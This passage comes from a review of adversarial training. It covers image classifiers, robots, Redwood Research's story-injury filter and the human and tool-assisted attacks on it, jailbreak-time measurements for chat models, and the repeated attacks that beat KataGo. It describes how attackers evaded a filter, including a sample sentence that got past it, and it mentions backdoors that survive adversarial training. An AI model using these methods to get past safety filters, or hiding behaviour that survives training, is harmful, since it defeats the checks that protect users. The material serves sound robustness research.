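The proof holds for the invented data, but whether it applies to photographs is disputed. A photo of a cat and a photo of a dog nearly always differ somewhere by much more than the budget. So a rule can exist that labels both correctly under every permitted alteration, and people seem to come fairly close to having one. On this view, networks lose accuracy because they have too little data or capacity to learn the rule. Recent results partly support this view. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, Wu and colleagues' hardened network from 2025 is slightly more accurate than the ordinary network in Shafahi and colleagues' 2019 comparison, although a modern network trained purely for ordinary accuracy would do better. Some loss may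 be unavoidable on the few photos that the attacks make ambiguous even to people.

### Hardening a working robot

Losing a few points of accuracy can matter for a robot, because it makes decisions continuously and can act on every mistake. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises hand gestures in camera images, which switch the following on or off. Another turns laser distance readings into movements.

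The researchers fine-tuned the gesture network adversarially at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. Even the larger budget allows only changes too small for a person to see. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, such as driving out of a garage or facing direct sunlight. The robot switched modes by mistake twice with the ordinarily trained network, twice with the one hardened at 1/255, and 18 times with the one hardened at 2/255.

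For the movement network, the team used a stricter method related to adversarial training, which guarantees the right behaviour throughout a defined set of inputs. Here, it guaranteed that the robot would never drive forward when the laser detected something within 20 centimetres. The researchers found laser readings that would make the ordinary network, which lacked this guarantee, drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. Yet the ordinary network completed all seven navigation scenarios, while networks with increasingly strict versions of the guarantee completed five, four and none of them.

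The hardened movement networks failed while driving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covered. They had apparently become too unlikely to drive forward, so the robot could not get down a narrow hallway. The gesture errors were spread across the scenarios. Which network is safer depends on how likely an attack is, though the ordinary one clearly worked better when there was no attacker.

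The gesture network had only 1,825 training images, and the team fine-tuned just its last few layers, so better methods might have done less damage. Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested that with 456 models on three tasks in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022). They tried bigger networks partly because of a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke. A network with about $n$ weights can fit $n$ training examples, but it needs about $n \times d$ weights to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. For CIFAR-10 that would be 50,000 × 3,072, or roughly 154 million weights.

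Size did help. On a new gesture test, the largest vision transformer, with 304 million weights, scored 88.9% after the most advanced hardening, compared with 85.9% after ordinary training. The best network with ordinary training was a much smaller transformer, which scored 94.1%. In simulated driving, most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs without leaving the road in seasons included in the training data, while none of the networks hardened at the larger budgets drove safely. Hardening also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which the training data didn't include. The team concluded that the harm to ordinary performance still outweighed the gains from the newer methods by an order of magnitude.

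### When more training makes things worse

Ordinary networks usually keep improving, or at least get no worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks often get worse. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy on test photos shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as it got better at resisting attacks on its training photos. On ImageNet, at an attack budget of 4/255, robust accuracy on test photos fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

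This decline, called robust overfitting, is gradual and also affects multi-step training, unlike the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures can keep rising throughout, so a developer has to run attacks on held-out pictures to notice the decline.

Stopping training at the best point matched much of the improvement that researchers had credited to better algorithms. With early stopping, the 2017 method had a robust error rate of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a well-known successor. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but TRADES had benefited from the same kind of choice.

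More data can eliminate robust overfitting, as it did in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) when the researchers added 500,000 machine-labelled images to CIFAR-10. A fixed limit on training time would therefore be wrong for a developer with plenty of data. It is better to monitor robust accuracy on images not used in training and stop when it falls.

### Starting late

Adversarial training can do harm late in a run, and it may also waste computation early on. Gupta and colleagues saved the attacks made at each stage of training and tried them on the finished network. It classified images altered by the early attacks almost as well as unaltered ones. Those attacks exploited weights that had since changed completely, so the computation used on them had achieved very little.

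They therefore trained normally until the loss levelled off, then switched to ten-step attacks. For the large CIFAR-10 network, this cut training time from 14.7 hours to 7.8, which implies a switch after about 85 of the 155 epochs. Robust accuracy rose from 48.5% to 49.7%, and ordinary accuracy from 86.8% to 87.9%. Adding early stopping cut training time to 4.1 hours and raised robust accuracy to 53.6%. A smaller network, ResNet-50, saved a similar share of training time but lost nearly a point of ordinary accuracy and gained almost no robustness.

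Switching to adversarial training after the first cut in the learning rate lowered both kinds of accuracy, because each update was by then too small for the network to adapt to the attacks. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a developer could not simply finish ordinary training and then harden the network.

Jeddi and colleagues did so later that year by raising the learning rate again. They trained a network normally for 200 epochs, then adversarially for ten. The learning rate started low to preserve what the network had learned, then rose and quickly fell, leaving little time for overfitting. *DeepFool* (2015) had already used a short final round like this, fine-tuning networks on adversarial images for five epochs.

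On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of adversarial training after ordinary training produced 51.7% robust accuracy and 88.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for a slightly larger network trained adversarially throughout. The reported training time fell from 5,418 minutes to 486. The lower figure appears to leave out the ordinary training, which took about 780 minutes for a similar network. Including it would make the method about four times faster, instead of eleven. A developer who already has a trained network only needs to run the adversarial epochs.

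The gain in robustness is less convincing. The comparison network had trained to the end, so it may well have suffered from robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network reached 56.8%, but against a ten-step attack, whereas Jeddi and colleagues used 20 steps. Late hardening may therefore take less computation than a well-run full course of adversarial training but produce a less robust network.

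In *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021) reported a clearer loss. They used software to search for a good network design, then adversarially trained the best one. This took about two days in total on CIFAR-10, compared with about 14 for an earlier method that made robustness a goal of the search itself. Robust accuracy was almost the same (46.4% compared with 46.3%), but ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 93.2% for the earlier method. The late training also tended to collapse unless the team gradually increased both the strength of the attacks and their share of each batch.

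### Starting from someone else's network

Many developers adapt a network that somebody else has trained on a huge collection of pictures, and the quality of that first training can greatly affect how robust the result is. Jeddi and colleagues applied their ten epochs of adversarial training to two ImageNet networks of the same design, at a budget of 2/255. The standard network reached 43.0% robust accuracy. The other, which had already learned from about a billion extra images, reached 50.5%, even though its adversarial training used only the normal ImageNet photos.

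Another option is to harden the network during pretraining as well. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika's *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) used adversarial training on both the original dataset and the new one to improve robustness. The drawback is the computation needed to attack the large original dataset, though this could be spread over several later products.

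Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, studied networks pretrained without adversarial training, as nearly all popular public models are. They adapted six of these networks to five new tasks, such as telling aircraft models apart. Full-strength attacks from the first epoch often stopped the network from learning the new task. At an attack strength of 4/255, one network learned almost nothing about car models for 25 of the 50 epochs, and almost nothing about aircraft for more than 30.

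Their remedy was to use no attacks for the first 12 epochs and then increase the budget steadily until epoch 37. An abrupt switch to full strength usually wrecked the network's accuracy for good. They also tried networks that had already had adversarial pretraining. These are the results for one design, ConvNeXt, with accuracy on unaltered pictures followed by accuracy under attack at 4/255:

| Starting network and fine-tuning | Aircraft | Cars | Everyday objects |
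|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full-strength attacks throughout | 7.6% / 4.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% | 83.3% / 61.5% |
| Ordinary, gradual increase | 78.4% / 38.0% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 89.4% / 61.5% |
| Already hardened, full-strength attacks throughout | 78.3% / 62.0% | 86.1% / 68.4% | 85.2% / 67.1% |

The gradual increase restored ordinary accuracy, but the networks hardened in pretraining were more robust on all three tasks, including by 24 points on aircraft. This is some of the most direct evidence that early hardening has lasting value, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the hardened networks received adversarial training twice and the two starting networks may have differed in other ways. The attacks in the table took only ten steps, so stronger ones would probably lower all the robust scores.

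Hardening large general-purpose vision models late in training still gives modest results. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with captions and can sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes fine-tuning it on attacked web pictures and their captions, using the same method as its original training. Averaged over several datasets and attacks, robust accuracy reached 35.6%, or 38.4% with extra loss terms that constrained how the model represented attacked pictures. The attack budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

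## A text filter trained against human attackers

An image classifier does well by the field's standards if it resists attack on half to three quarters of its inputs, but that rate would be far too low for a system whose mistakes could be disastrous. In mid-2021, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, began testing whether adversarial training could reduce one kind of language-model failure close to zero. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported the results.

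The researchers define "high-stakes reliability" as completing an entire deployment without a single catastrophic failure, while still doing the intended job well. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophic output if they look closely, but can't check every output. A developer might pay for checks on tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not on the hundreds of millions that follow. The system therefore has to learn from the checked outputs how to avoid catastrophic failures when nobody is checking.

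### The task

The researchers used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to add a fourth that introduced no new injury. The researchers defined injury broadly to cover anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness, death, and news that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. There was no perturbation budget, so an attacker could write any story.

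The system's generator, a language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, proposed sentences. Its classifier, a much smaller model, read the story with each proposed sentence and scored, from 0 to 1, how likely the sentence was to contain an injury. If the score was above a cut-off, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. The researchers adversarially trained only the classifier.

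The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on 166,210 snippets labelled by contractors. Each snippet had three sentences of story and a fourth to be judged. Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the researchers searched for sentences likely to describe them, such as those with "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". About 10% of the snippets were labelled as describing an injury.

### Three rounds of attack

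In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page where they could check the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it contained an injury and the score was below 0.05.

In the second, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 rewrote those snippets with different names and details. The researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted, and people labelled them.

In the third, contractors edited snippets that already contained an injury, using a software tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking a word opened a menu of plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

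In one session, the original sentence, in which a character expected to search "over a hundred bodies" in a building, scored 0.67. The attacker accepted dozens of suggested replacements and added a clause about smuggling. After 22 minutes the sentence scored 0.0026, although it still mentioned a hundred "mummified rotting bodies".

| Source of attack examples | Number used in training | Share labelled as injuries |
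|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Edited with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Snippets that turned out not to contain an injury stayed in the training data with the labels people had given them. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for each new one they added, so every classifier trained on the same number of snippets. Attack examples made up about 11% of the final training data.

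### Results

To measure robustness, the researchers timed the attackers. They divided the hours that contractors spent attacking a classifier by the number of successful attacks. These are the average minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Attackers | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

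The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions. Training therefore appears to have fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

The researchers found no improvement on ordinary stories. They collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these, and the two intermediate versions missed three and two. The final classifier caught a mention of a dead character that the first had missed, but it missed a hint that another character had been hurt or ill. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

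The miss rate was low even before adversarial training because the cut-off was so strict. The system rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.002, so it also rejected roughly a quarter of harmless snippets (25.5% with the first classifier and 24.5% with the last). Filtering barely lowered the quality of the stories. Raters who compared the final system's sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference.

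A story can continue in many ways, so the system can throw away many good sentences and still continue the story well. Ziegler agreed in an interview (Filan 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*) that this had made quality easier to maintain, and guessed that a filter this strict would do more damage on tasks with fewer acceptable answers.

The miss rate also isn't quite the number that matters to a user. In a battle scene, the system might draw 20 sentences before the classifier accepts one, which gives the classifier 20 chances to make a mistake. The researchers therefore gave more weight to stories where acceptance was rare:

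$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{accepted injuries}} 1/p(x)}{\sum_{\text{all accepted snippets}} 1/p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of proposed sentences that the classifier accepts for story $x$. If it accepts one in 20, the snippet has a weight of 20. The estimated failure rate was 3.0 in 100,000 for the first classifier and 2.2 in 100,000 for the last, but the error ranges overlap almost entirely. At the lower rate, a system that wrote 100 million sentences would introduce about 2,200 injuries.

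### What doubling the attacker's time establishes

The timing results are good evidence that adversarial training made this kind of attack harder. The contractors didn't know which classifier they were attacking, and the time roughly doubled both with and without the tool. But a doubling can matter very little when a single failure is unacceptable. If successes come at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in $T$ minutes is

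$$P = 1 - e^{-T/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the average time per success. For an attacker who has the tool and an hour to spend, raising $\tau$ from 13 to 26 minutes lowers the chance of success from 99% to 90%. Over a working day, success is practically certain against either classifier. Raising the average from 26 minutes to a working year of about 2,000 hours would take roughly 12 more doublings, and nothing in the experiment shows whether further rounds of training would keep producing them.

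An attack time also depends on who is attacking and what counts as a success. The contractors had advantages that outsiders would normally lack, including a live score and the highlighted words. But they tended to reuse a few tactics, and many of their successes were borderline. One randomly chosen success against the final classifier only implied that someone's throat had been cut the day before. Such borderline successes occurred partly because the test mistakenly gave labellers no "Unsure" option, so they had to decide whether ambiguous snippets counted as injuries.

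A Redwood researcher using the same tool took about an hour to find a much worse failure, a sentence that began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and went on to discuss camouflaged ships and espionage. The average of 26 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long a different attacker would need to find a serious failure.

Testers still use attacker time to judge the defences of chat models. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. This gain is much larger than Redwood's, but the institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Davies also reports that the time depends heavily on the request, with jailbreaks taking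 about five hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

These times are for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Redwood measured the time to find one bad snippet, and its attackers had to start again for the next. Someone who spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak can reuse it or publish it, so the time spent per harmful answer may soon be close to zero.

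Long attack times can also come from a filter that blocks too much. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested against universal jailbreaks. Red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the filters, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The tested version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The estimate of hours is uncertain partly because it relies on a survey of the attackers. Participants also reported their own development time for the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

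*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead measures robustness by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. Two of the four leading models were jailbroken for under $300 each, and the other two resisted the attacks.

### What Redwood revised

Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for many more nines of reliability, meaning a system that works at least 99.99% of the time, even under attack. A month later, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under the username dmz (2022), that the tone of Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. The team had neither reduced the rate of random failures nor eliminated the most blatant ones. It had since taken only about 40 minutes to find another violent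 death that the final classifier accepted.

The retrospective also cast doubt on what the classifier had learned. With a cut-off of 0.5, so that a snippet counted as an injury only if the classifier rated that more likely than not, it classed over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless, even though most of the tool-assisted examples in its training data were labelled "injury". Training had apparently pushed the scores of such snippets above the very strict cut-off without teaching the model to recognise the injuries in them. The team suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to give higher scores to text that showed signs of the team's attack tool. If so, the doubled attack time would overstate its robustness to other kinds of attack.

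The team blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which rewarded ambiguous injuries over obvious ones. It had also updated the target only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using a trick that worked. Retraining after many small batches would have blocked each trick sooner and forced contractors to look for others. Because of these flaws, the team didn't consider the project fair evidence against adversarial training either.

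The task itself was another regret, because the broad definition of injury made the classifier responsible for every ambiguous hint. Ziegler would have preferred to test on a narrow definition of catastrophe and train on a wider one, to leave a safety margin. Most of the misses also came from a small model failing to understand a story, which should happen less as models improve. Redwood was more worried about a capable model that behaves well in training and misbehaves on purpose later. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that hidden behaviour deliberately planted in a language model could survive adversarial training.

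Shlegeris and Greenblatt were harsher in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026. Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, said the project had gone "surprisingly badly" and had little influence on later filters, including Anthropic's. He also attributed the overstated announcement to pressure to look strong while Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff.

Most of the expense was human labour. The 100 final training runs took a modest 12 hours each on a single graphics card, but the project used more than 100 labellers, and its test set alone needed over 200,000 labels. The researchers had tried to train a language model to write the attacks instead. They had no automatic way to check whether a snippet contained an injury, so they rewarded the model for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. But the disagreement was often only a false alarm by one classifier,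 and the attacks lacked variety.

They had also argued that an automated attacker could not work reliably in principle, since a model that could identify the snippets describing injuries could itself serve as the classifier. Filan objected that an automated attacker could still find promising snippets for people to label, which would give the classifier new information. Ziegler agreed and called the original argument "a little bit overstated". According to Greenblatt, by the time of the podcast developers relied much more on language models than on contractors to generate attacks. OpenAI has used an automated attacker to harden its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

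## KataGo: patching a superhuman Go program after it was beaten

Redwood's attackers spent much of their time on an outdated target, and many of their successes were borderline. The board game Go avoids both problems because researchers can retrain a software attacker against each new version of the defender, and the rules determine who won.

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search then plays out the promising moves and runs the network on the resulting positions. Each run is roughly one "visit", and more visits per move mean stronger play.

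If adversarial training can make any system robust, KataGo should be a good candidate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play far better than people do. An attacker has to choose from a limited set of legal moves, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write whatever they like. Go is also a contest, so learning to handle hostile play should make a program better at its ordinary job. Unlike the invented problem with strong and weak clues, Go doesn't force a choice between accuracy and robustness.

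KataGo's lead over people has limits. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not read the weights. It would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

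A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, the new attacker learned a quite different strategy, the cyclic attack.

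In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, and removes it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. In a cyclic attack, the attacker first places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. Once KataGo's stones form a closed ring around the group, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the trapped stones in the middle, as an amateur easily would, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

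This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

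Wang and colleagues estimated that the attack took 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics card running for a day), or about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that training KataGo took 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to about 10%.

An attacker who repeated all of KataGo's training would use 100% of its compute and win about half the games, because a program wins half its games against itself. An attacker who wins 97% with a tenth of the compute has therefore found a specific weakness. These shares of compute are upper limits, since someone may find a way to train the same attack with less.

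### Adding attack positions to KataGo's training

KataGo's ongoing public training project added adversarial training in December 2022. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way. Playing these games to the end trained the network on who actually won from such positions. Online players contributed more examples over time, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

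The patch worked against the attacker it was based on. By May 2023, that attacker had lost all 50 test games against KataGo, even with KataGo using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against patched versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had undergone a full year of this training, in two ways. They trained the cyclic attacker further, and it then won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also trained an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy, and it learned a new one.

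In the gift attack, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. Go has a rule against recreating an earlier board position, which makes the recapture illegal, so a group of the attacker's stones that would otherwise have died survives. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, so KataGo had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. David Wu found that older versions misjudged the same positions, which suggests that the patch did not create the weakness.

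In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attackers to the training. Against the May 2024 version, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then took the retrained attacker from 2023 and trained it for another 293 GPU-days against the newest KataGo. It learned to build a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

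| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by attacker | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
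| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares include the compute spent on the earlier attackers that each attacker was built from. For someone who already had the 2023 attacker, beating the May 2024 version of KataGo took only 0.7% of KataGo's compute, and the attacker was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

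### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Patching by hand depends on somebody noticing each new attack, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to keep up its ordinary Go. When the defender's win rate levelled off, they froze it and trained the attacker against it. The attacker first faced a defender that hardly searched, and the researchers typically doubled the defender's search visits each time the attacker was winning comfortably.

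With 256 visits per move, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against, and it kept beating the earlier attackers too. The defenders rarely reached 100%, which is odd given how badly the attackers play.

Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defenders. In the fourth round, the attacker needed 1,195 GPU-days and the defender 8, partly because the researchers had chosen poor practice opponents for the attacker. To save compute, they trained the attackers in rounds five to eight only against defenders using at most 64 visits. Three of those four attackers did badly once the defender searched even a little, so some later defenders trained against weak opponents.

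No defender had trained against the ninth attacker, so it was used to test the final defender. The attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had used 26% as much compute as the defender.

Real attackers would not have the earlier defenders to practise on, so Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker against only the final defender. It started from the same early version as the gift attacker, saved before the cyclic strategy appeared. After 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the defender's 28,296, it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

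Most of that total went into training on ordinary Go before the hardening began. The hardening used about 6,600 GPU-days, nearly all of them to train attackers. The new attacker therefore used about a fifth as much compute as the hardening.

The new attacker had converged on a ring again, but a more intricate one. The attacker leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, while the defender's ring comes to depend on a few loose links of a kind that is normally very safe. Finally, the attacker threatens to cut one of these links. The defender repairs it when it should capture some of the exposed stones, and loses the entire ring.

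Nine rounds did not prepare the defender for this because the attacks had all been similar. Each attacker started from the previous one and varied the size and place of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. The defender learned to handle those variations without learning what they had in common. A human player who can beat the first attack has very little left to learn, because the same reply beats nearly all of them.

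The defender was much harder to beat when it searched more. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker won only 4% of games. Another attacker, trained from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both attackers had stopped improving by then, but that doesn't prove the defender was secure at 4,096 visits. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly started winning, and the ninth attacker shows the defender still had weaknesses left to find.

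Hardening also made the program worse at Go, although in theory there is no trade-off between robustness and strength. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the hardened version. The researchers had accepted some loss of strength for the sake of robustness, but they had also simplified KataGo's normal training, so the attack games may not explain all of the decline.

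### A different kind of network

Wang and colleagues' attacker could sometimes beat other Go programs without retraining. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people using its strategy have beaten several more. All these programs probably use convolutional networks, which work outwards from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group of stones is safe that fails on larger groups.

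To check, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program had no adversarial training. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After about 400 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

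The attacker used almost five times as much compute as the transformer, counting all the attacker's earlier training, though the transformer had used only 563 GPU-days. Still, the result shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness. The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) alternates the two, which raised the win rate against a set of KataGo networks from 53.6% to 60.9% on the full-sized board. According to the project's web page, the mixed network also defends better against the cyclic attacker than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. These tests used existing attacks, though, and KataGo's patched versions also did well until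 somebody trained a new attacker against them.

### Why the weakness keeps coming back

Because convolutional networks can't be the only cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself never faces an opponent with skills it lacks. If it misjudges an endangered ring as safe, neither side attacks the ring, and the games contain nothing to correct the mistake.

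Wu gives a more detailed account in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026). He thinks that networks rely on patterns that are nearly always right, and that rings, groups of stones that loop back on themselves, are too rare in ordinary games for the networks to learn the exceptions. One such pattern concerns eyes. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two eyes, which are empty points that the opponent can't fill. An apparent eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four diagonal points around it, but in a ring it can still be real.

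Adding examples by hand fixes most of the positions KataGo got wrong, but Wu doubts that it can fix them all. Rings differ in size, the eyes they contain and how many empty points each group has left, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. The number of combinations grows much faster than anyone can supply examples. People usually need only a few examples to understand the idea.

The results so far fit two explanations, which have different consequences for adversarial training. One is that the attacks were too similar, in which case a larger and more varied collection should eventually remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think this is possible because defending against any one fixed attack took so little compute, and they suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks or training against a population of different opponents. The other explanation is that networks of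 this kind can't form the general idea of a ring, in which case each batch of examples will protect only against attacks that resemble it. The nine-round experiment can't show which is right, because its attackers varied only in a narrow sense.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the first patch had affected the right part of the network. They compared a ring with an almost identical position in which one stone broke the ring, and a few internal signals differed sharply between the two. The patch changed those signals on the ring in much the same way as breaking the ring did, but this change was not enough to stop the retrained attacker.

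Patching did increase the compute needed to attack KataGo. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used a total of 3,671 GPU-days, 1.7 times as much as the original attacker, and won less often. This was still about 10% of the compute used to train KataGo, but only because KataGo's own training compute had almost doubled in the meantime. The ninth attacker in the automated experiment used 3.3 times as much compute as the original and also won less often. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the patches left attackers with fewer options. One of the retrained attackers built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time.

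All of those comparisons are at 4,096 visits or more. When the defender searched less, hardening seems to have added little or nothing to the compute needed to beat it. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker won over 60% of games against the nine-round defender after 500 GPU-days of training, fewer than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the unpatched KataGo. Doubling or tripling the compute needed for an attack might deter a hobbyist, but it would not protect a system that somebody had a strong reason to attack.

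It is unclear whether starting earlier would have helped, because none of these experiments trained a network on attack positions from the beginning. KataGo had used about 23,100 GPU-days before the first such positions entered its training. The first patch took several hundred million training steps to sharply reduce the original attacker's win rate, while the 2024 additions worked sooner. The network may have been building on what it had already learned about rings, but the two patches also used different positions, so the comparison is rough.

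Work on KataGo's blind spots continued through 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page, which offers specialised versions for download. In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but called the underlying issue "still unsolved". By September 2026, KataGo's main training run had switched to transformer models. These may well play better, but the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect the change of design alone to stop a newly trained attacker.

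## Chat models trained against jailbreaks

In the nine-round KataGo experiment, training the attackers took far more computation than training the defenders. The imbalance is even greater for chat models. Projected gradient descent finds attacks on images quickly because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but a user can't type something one tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker who adds 20 tokens to a request, from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about $10^{90}$ suffixes to choose from.

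GCG, the automated attack that needs hundreds of thousands of model queries, uses the gradient only to shortlist promising single-token swaps, then runs the model on the candidates to see which of them helps. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that one attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes 20 minutes on an A100, a high-end AI chip. Training needs thousands of attacks, so earlier researchers had trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts instead, with poor results.

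### R2D2: searching for text during training

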